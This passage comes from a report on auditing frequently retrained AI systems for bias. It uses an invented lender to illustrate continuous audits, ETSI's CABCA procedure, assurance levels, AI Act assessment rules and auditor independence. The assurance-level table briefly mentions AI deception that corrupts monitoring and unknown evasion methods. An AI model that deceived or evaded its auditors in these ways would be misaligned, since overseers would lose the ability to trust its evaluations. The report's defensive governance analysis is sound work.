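The audit contract should specify the rates, groups, population, decision margin and statistical method, and what happens if the result is inconclusive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends registering such a plan before anyone knows the results. It also recommends that auditors be free to set the metrics themselves, because a company that chooses them can steer the audit away from its weak points.

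Between full audits, the auditor needs a continuous feed of evidence. For the lender, this would include the hash of each version, a log of updates, decisions broken down by group, staff overrides and complaints. The auditor also needs to draw some individual records at random. With totals alone, it could check the lender's arithmetic but not the figures behind it, as was the case for Guidehouse with Meta. The auditor should suspend its verdict if the feed is interrupted, because otherwise a lender with bad results would have an incentive to send nothing.

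Every verdict should have an expiry date, as authorisations do under *R-BED*, but a date is not enough for a system that changes monthly. The verdict should also lapse if the lender makes an update outside its documented plan, or if the mix of applicants changes beyond a stated limit. The verdict on the lender's system might cover "versions produced by the documented retraining plan, until 31 December, as long as the salaried shares of the two groups differ by less than 43 percentage points".

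A failed check also needs consequences, which New York's hiring law lacks. The contract or a regulator could require the lender to stop retraining or return to an earlier version within, say, five working days of losing its verdict. It is safer for the auditor to decide only whether the verdict stands, because an auditor who chose which version the lender should run would later have to judge that choice.

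Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company's board, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report. The public would get a summary of the scope, the level of confidence and the conclusions, with the auditor's confirmation that the summary is fair. The company can correct factual errors in the draft, and the final record should include its objections where appropriate. Brundage and colleagues also imagine a public website showing the current status of each company's audits. For a system that retrains, the entry should give the dates of the last update and the last audit.

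### How ETSI's continuous audits work

The most detailed published procedure comes from ETSI, one of the EU's three official standards organisations. Its *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (CABCA, 2026) is a technical specification for checking a system automatically and repeatedly against rules that apply to it. The AI Act does not require companies to use the specification.

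The company first collects the applicable laws, standards and policies in one document. It then breaks them down into requirements that software can test. The table applies these steps to the lender, with invented details.

| Step | The lender's version |
|---|---|
| Collected rules | Non-discrimination law, the AI Act and the lender's own policy |
| Quality dimension | Avoidance of unwanted bias |
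| Risk | Retraining penalises self-employment, which hurts group B more |
| Requirement | No update may widen the approval gap by more than 2 points |
| Metric | Gap on the probe set minus January's gap, in percentage points |
| Measurement | Run each new version on the probe set, and keep the results for three years |

Every company must include the dimensions of unwanted bias, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also justify each threshold, state how often it will test each requirement and identify sources of uncertainty in its measurements.

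A new assessment starts on a schedule, when the company releases a new model, or after a warning such as data drift, falling performance or a security anomaly. Software collects the evidence, compares it with the thresholds and updates the system's status. In one of ETSI's hypothetical examples, a retailer's sales-forecasting system is checked daily for how far recent data have moved from the training data. The index that measures this drift stays above its limit of 0.20 for three days and reaches 0.27. The system temporarily becomes "non-conformant", and its owner has eight days to retrain it and change how it processes data.

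Neither of the two worked examples concerns bias. A bias audit needs its own metric because retraining on recent data, the remedy in this example, can return the drift index to normal while widening a gap between groups. CABCA would detect the wider gap only if the company had also set a limit for it.

The company can review the results itself, pass them to an outside auditor or use them to obtain a certificate. The certification body's software could read the evidence continuously and renew or revoke the certificate automatically. ETSI calls this a "living certificate". The company is liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for applying the rules correctly.

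This procedure has several weaknesses for an independent bias audit:

- The company being audited drafts the metrics and thresholds. An outside auditor should verify or formally accept them, but starts from the company's draft.
- A company can accept a risk instead of reducing it, and that risk then drops out of the assessment.
- The specification does not prescribe a statistical test, so frequent checks could cause false alarms.
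- A new model starts an assessment, but an agent that saves notes has no new model, and a system that learns from every case has no separate releases. Both need scheduled checks or triggers of their own, such as every 500 saved notes.

An auditor can deal with all four in the contract by setting the bias metrics itself, refusing to exclude bias risks, specifying an anytime-valid test, and adding triggers for changes in memory.

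### How much an auditor takes on trust

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much evidence supports an audit's conclusion. They write about the safety and security of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI and do not discuss bias in lending, but readers of a bias audit also need to know how much the auditor verified.

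| Level | Length | Typical evidence | What the auditor can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's workings, logs, decision records, interviews | Problems outside the sampled areas, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
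| 3, high | Several years | Full access to models, training data and internal messages about safety | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Evasion methods that nobody yet knows | Several million dollars a year |

At the first level, the auditor largely relies on what the company says. Brundage and colleagues warn that conclusions reached this way soon go out of date. At the second level and above, the auditor also checks that the models it examined are the ones in use. A lender that retrains monthly needs at least that check, although it may not need the rest of a second-level audit. In January 2026, only the first level was achievable. The researchers expected the second to be ready by mid-2026 and thought the other two might be possible in 2027 with enough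 investment.

#### Downgrading old findings

Brundage and colleagues recommend matching the timing of checks to the speed of change. An auditor might review a company's management once or twice a year, look at each major release or incident when it happens, and monitor the system's behaviour automatically. Every finding should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its settings. If one of them changes materially, the finding is flagged or downgraded until the auditor reviews it. Aviation already has a similar rule. An organisation must apply for an amended approval when its activities no longer fit the one it has.

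It is hard to decide which changes are material. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this for AI and warn auditors against overreacting. If every retraining suspended the lender's verdict, it would be suspended twelve times a year and people would stop paying attention. A bias audit can partly avoid the problem because its decision margin already sets how much wider a gap may become. It is harder to set a limit for design changes, such as a new type of input, which may affect a group that nobody has measured.

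Experience with repeated certification is limited. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical method for certifying AI systems and demonstrates it on an emergency-braking scenario, but leaves certification across successive software updates for future work.

### When the AI Act requires an outside assessor

The AI Act does not require a third-party audit for most high-risk systems. Article 43 of the text adopted in 2024 sets out who carries out the conformity assessment before release. A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has approved to do these assessments.

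| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote identification and emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied the official standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Other uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring, recruitment and exam scoring | The provider |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

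The lender's credit model therefore needs no outside assessor, however often it retrains. The provider checks its own quality management system (the procedures by which it designs, tests and updates the model) and technical documentation. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses.

When the Act's own procedure involves a notified body, Annex VII requires that body to approve the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation of each AI system. It can examine the training and test data, and carry out its own tests if the provider's are not good enough. The provider must report planned changes that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether they need a new assessment.

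Annex VII also requires periodic audits after approval to confirm that the provider still follows its quality management system, so these are mainly audits of the update process. The notified body may test the AI system again during these audits but does not have to, and the Annex sets no frequency for them. Certificates last up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for Annex I systems. A biometric system that retrains monthly could therefore go through 48 planned versions under one four-year certificate. The notified body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if it finds that the system no longer complies.

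A lender that wants an independent verdict on bias must therefore arrange one voluntarily, or because a customer, insurer or regulator asks for it.

### Keeping the auditor independent

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, including notified bodies and auditors under the Digital Services Act. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors can still fear losing the next contract even when their fee cannot depend on the result. They list other possible funding sources, including insurers, a regulator-run fund and an industry levy, but found too little evidence to recommend one. For their third level, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

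Until such a fund exists, the lender could sign a fixed three-year contract that it cannot end because of a bad report. This would protect the auditor for the first two years, before renewal becomes a concern. A regulator could also restrict the lender to auditors it has approved, as Malta's regulator does.

An auditor should not sell consulting to a company it audits. An auditor that had designed the lender's retraining checks would later be judging its own work. Brundage and colleagues also recommend a waiting period for staff who move between auditors and audited companies, and limits on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. Other professions often set that limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but a specialist auditor with few possible clients may be unable to stay below it.

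Rotating auditors prevents them from growing too close to their clients. The Digital Services Act, for example, bars a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. To keep the record continuous, the outgoing auditor should hand over its frozen reference models, and both firms should separately test at least one version of the system. If they measure gaps of 11 and 13 points on the same version and cases, the 2-point difference comes from their methods.

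Accreditation would give the lender some assurance that an auditor is competent. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates at several levels, with additional specialisms, and an oversight body that could withdraw a certificate. The oversight body could check an audit's quality by giving a second auditor the same access and comparing the conclusions. The proposed specialisms include cybersecurity and biosecurity but not discrimination. Accreditation for bias audits would have to cover statistics and the relevant non-discrimination law.

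#### When the auditor becomes part of operations

An auditor with a permanent feed may notice a widening gap before the lender does. If the auditor always warns the lender, the lender may cut back its own monitoring and rely on those warnings. The auditor then performs one of the controls it is supposed to assess. Engineers might also submit several candidate models for testing on the auditor's private cases and release whichever passes.

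The lender should remain responsible for detecting problems, and the auditor should record whether it did so in time. If the auditor finds a breach that the lender missed, it should report both the breach and the monitoring failure. The auditor can limit the lender to one submission per update, return only "pass" or "fail", and replace some of the private test cases each year. Someone other than the staff who handle the daily feed should decide the annual verdict, so that months of working with the lender's engineers influence it less.

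### Cost, secrecy, privacy and the shortage of auditors

By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, a lender with 8,000 applications a year would pay at least $37.50 per application for a first-level audit and $125 for a second-level one. Few small lenders could justify that. But these estimates are for companies with far more complicated systems, and an audit of one credit model has less to examine. Running the same test cases on each new version costs little once the software exists. Small lenders that buy their model from the same company can also share an audit of it, and CABCA lets one company's assessment incorporate a supplier's results. Each lender would still need a check on its own applicants.

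Lenders may also fear that an auditor will leak the model to competitors, but the auditor can measure approval gaps without seeing the model's parameters. If it needs them for other checks, Brundage and colleagues suggest that it inspect them on the company's premises or on monitored devices, with contractual penalties for leaks. They report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a secure computing environment that protects both the model and the evaluator's tests, though only with small models that were not in use. They also argue that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors may.

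Privacy is a harder problem in the EU, because the AI Act's restriction on sharing ethnicity data, read literally, applies to auditors too. The auditor could write the analysis program, have the lender run it inside its own systems and receive only the totals. To check that the lender ran the right program on the right data, the auditor can add invented applicants whose group and decision it already knows and see whether the totals change as expected. This arrangement protects individuals but makes the auditor more dependent on the lender, which the auditor should disclose in its report.

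There are also few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of the most capable AI systems. Bias audits draw on different skills, which many statisticians and accountants could learn. A lead auditor can bring in specialists for parts of the work, and academics could take on audits after extra training. If a law required audits of every adaptive system at once, auditors would have a strong incentive to do less thorough work. A safer law would first cover systems that affect many people and change often, then extend to others as the number of auditors grows.

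### A year's audit of the lender

The lender in this example retrains its model monthly and receives 1,000 applications per quarter from each group. All results are invented. Before the year starts, the lender and the auditor agree on three criteria:

- The approval gap must stay below 13 points unless the lender can justify a wider one.
- Updates may add no more than 3 points to the approval gap, compared with the frozen January model on the same applicants.
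- The gap in true-positive rates must not exceed 5 points.

They also agree on what will start a check.

| Trigger | What the auditor does | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Planned monthly retraining | Runs the new version on private test cases before release | Extends to the new version if the gap on these cases is at most 2 points wider than January's |
| End of a quarter | Compares the model in use with the January model | Ends if updates have clearly added more than 3 points |
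| An update outside the plan | Reassesses the system in full | Does not cover the new version until the auditor has finished |
| Salaried shares of A and B differ by more than 43 points | Measures the current gap and asks the lender to justify it | Suspended for current applicants |
| Several similar complaints | Reads the files and checks staff overrides | Continues unless the auditor finds a breach |
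| No evidence for five working days | Asks for the missing records and inspects the logs | Suspended until the records are complete |
| 31 December | Carries out a new baseline audit | Expires |

The auditor plans five statistical comparisons with the January model, one per quarter and one for the whole year. To keep the total risk of a false finding below 5%, it allows a 1% risk for each comparison. If the two models disagree on 4% of applicants, the margin of error is 2.3 percentage points for a quarter and 1.2 for the year.

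| Month | What happens | What the auditor concludes |
|---|---|---|
| January | The baseline audit finds a gap of 10 points (7.8 to 12.2) on last year's 4,000 applications per group | The approval gap is within the limit |
| February and March | Two planned updates have gaps of 10 and 11 points on the private cases, where January's gap was 10 | The verdict extends to both versions |
| April | Updates added 0.4 points in the first quarter (−1.9 to 2.7) | Updates are within the limit |
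| May | A planned update has a gap of 14 points on the private cases | The verdict does not extend to it, and the lender keeps April's version |
| July | Updates added 1.4 points in the second quarter (−0.9 to 3.7) | Inconclusive |
| August | Several applicants complain about one branch | Staff there overruled the model more often for group B |
| October | Updates added 0.6 points in the third quarter (−1.7 to 2.9), but the salaried shares now differ by 48 points | Updates are within the limit, but the verdict is suspended |
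| November | The lender proposes to add bank-transaction data | The change is outside the plan and needs a full reassessment |
| December | Updates added 0.7 points over the year (−0.5 to 1.9) | Updates were within the limit |

In July, the agreed response to an inconclusive result is to read the roughly 80 applications on which the two models disagreed. All the evidence about the effect of updating comes from these cases, so reading them may reveal a pattern too small to show up in the statistics.

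August's finding is about the branch, not the model. Complaints led the auditor to those files, so it cannot use them to estimate how often overrides hurt group B at other branches. For that estimate, it can ask for a random sample of files from those branches.

The October suspension happens even though the updates were not at fault. With a 48-point difference in salaried shares, the January model would produce an approval gap of about 30 × 0.48 = 14.4 points. The auditor may conclude that the gap has probably passed the limit, mainly because of the change in applicants. The auditor cannot yet say whether the wider gap is justified, because the new applicants' loans will not mature for another year.

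In November, the auditor's main concern is people without bank-transaction data, who may bank elsewhere or mostly use cash. The update could push them down the ranking, as lab results did to untested patients. The auditor has to compare approval rates for people with and without the data in each group before it can extend the verdict.

By December, the previous year's loans have matured, so the auditor can estimate the January model's true-positive rates. Even with a year's data, making exploratory loans to 5% of the applicants the model would otherwise have rejected leaves a margin of error of about 9.5 points on the gap between the two groups' rates. If the estimated gap is 1 point in favour of group A, the true gap could be anywhere from 8.5 points in favour of group B to 10.5 in favour of group A, so the auditor must call the result inconclusive. Approving 20% of such applicants would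 roughly halve the margin, but it would require 880 exploratory loans a year, of which about 640 would default.

For the second year, the auditor freezes the latest model as an additional reference and keeps the original January model, so that small permitted increases cannot add up from year to year.
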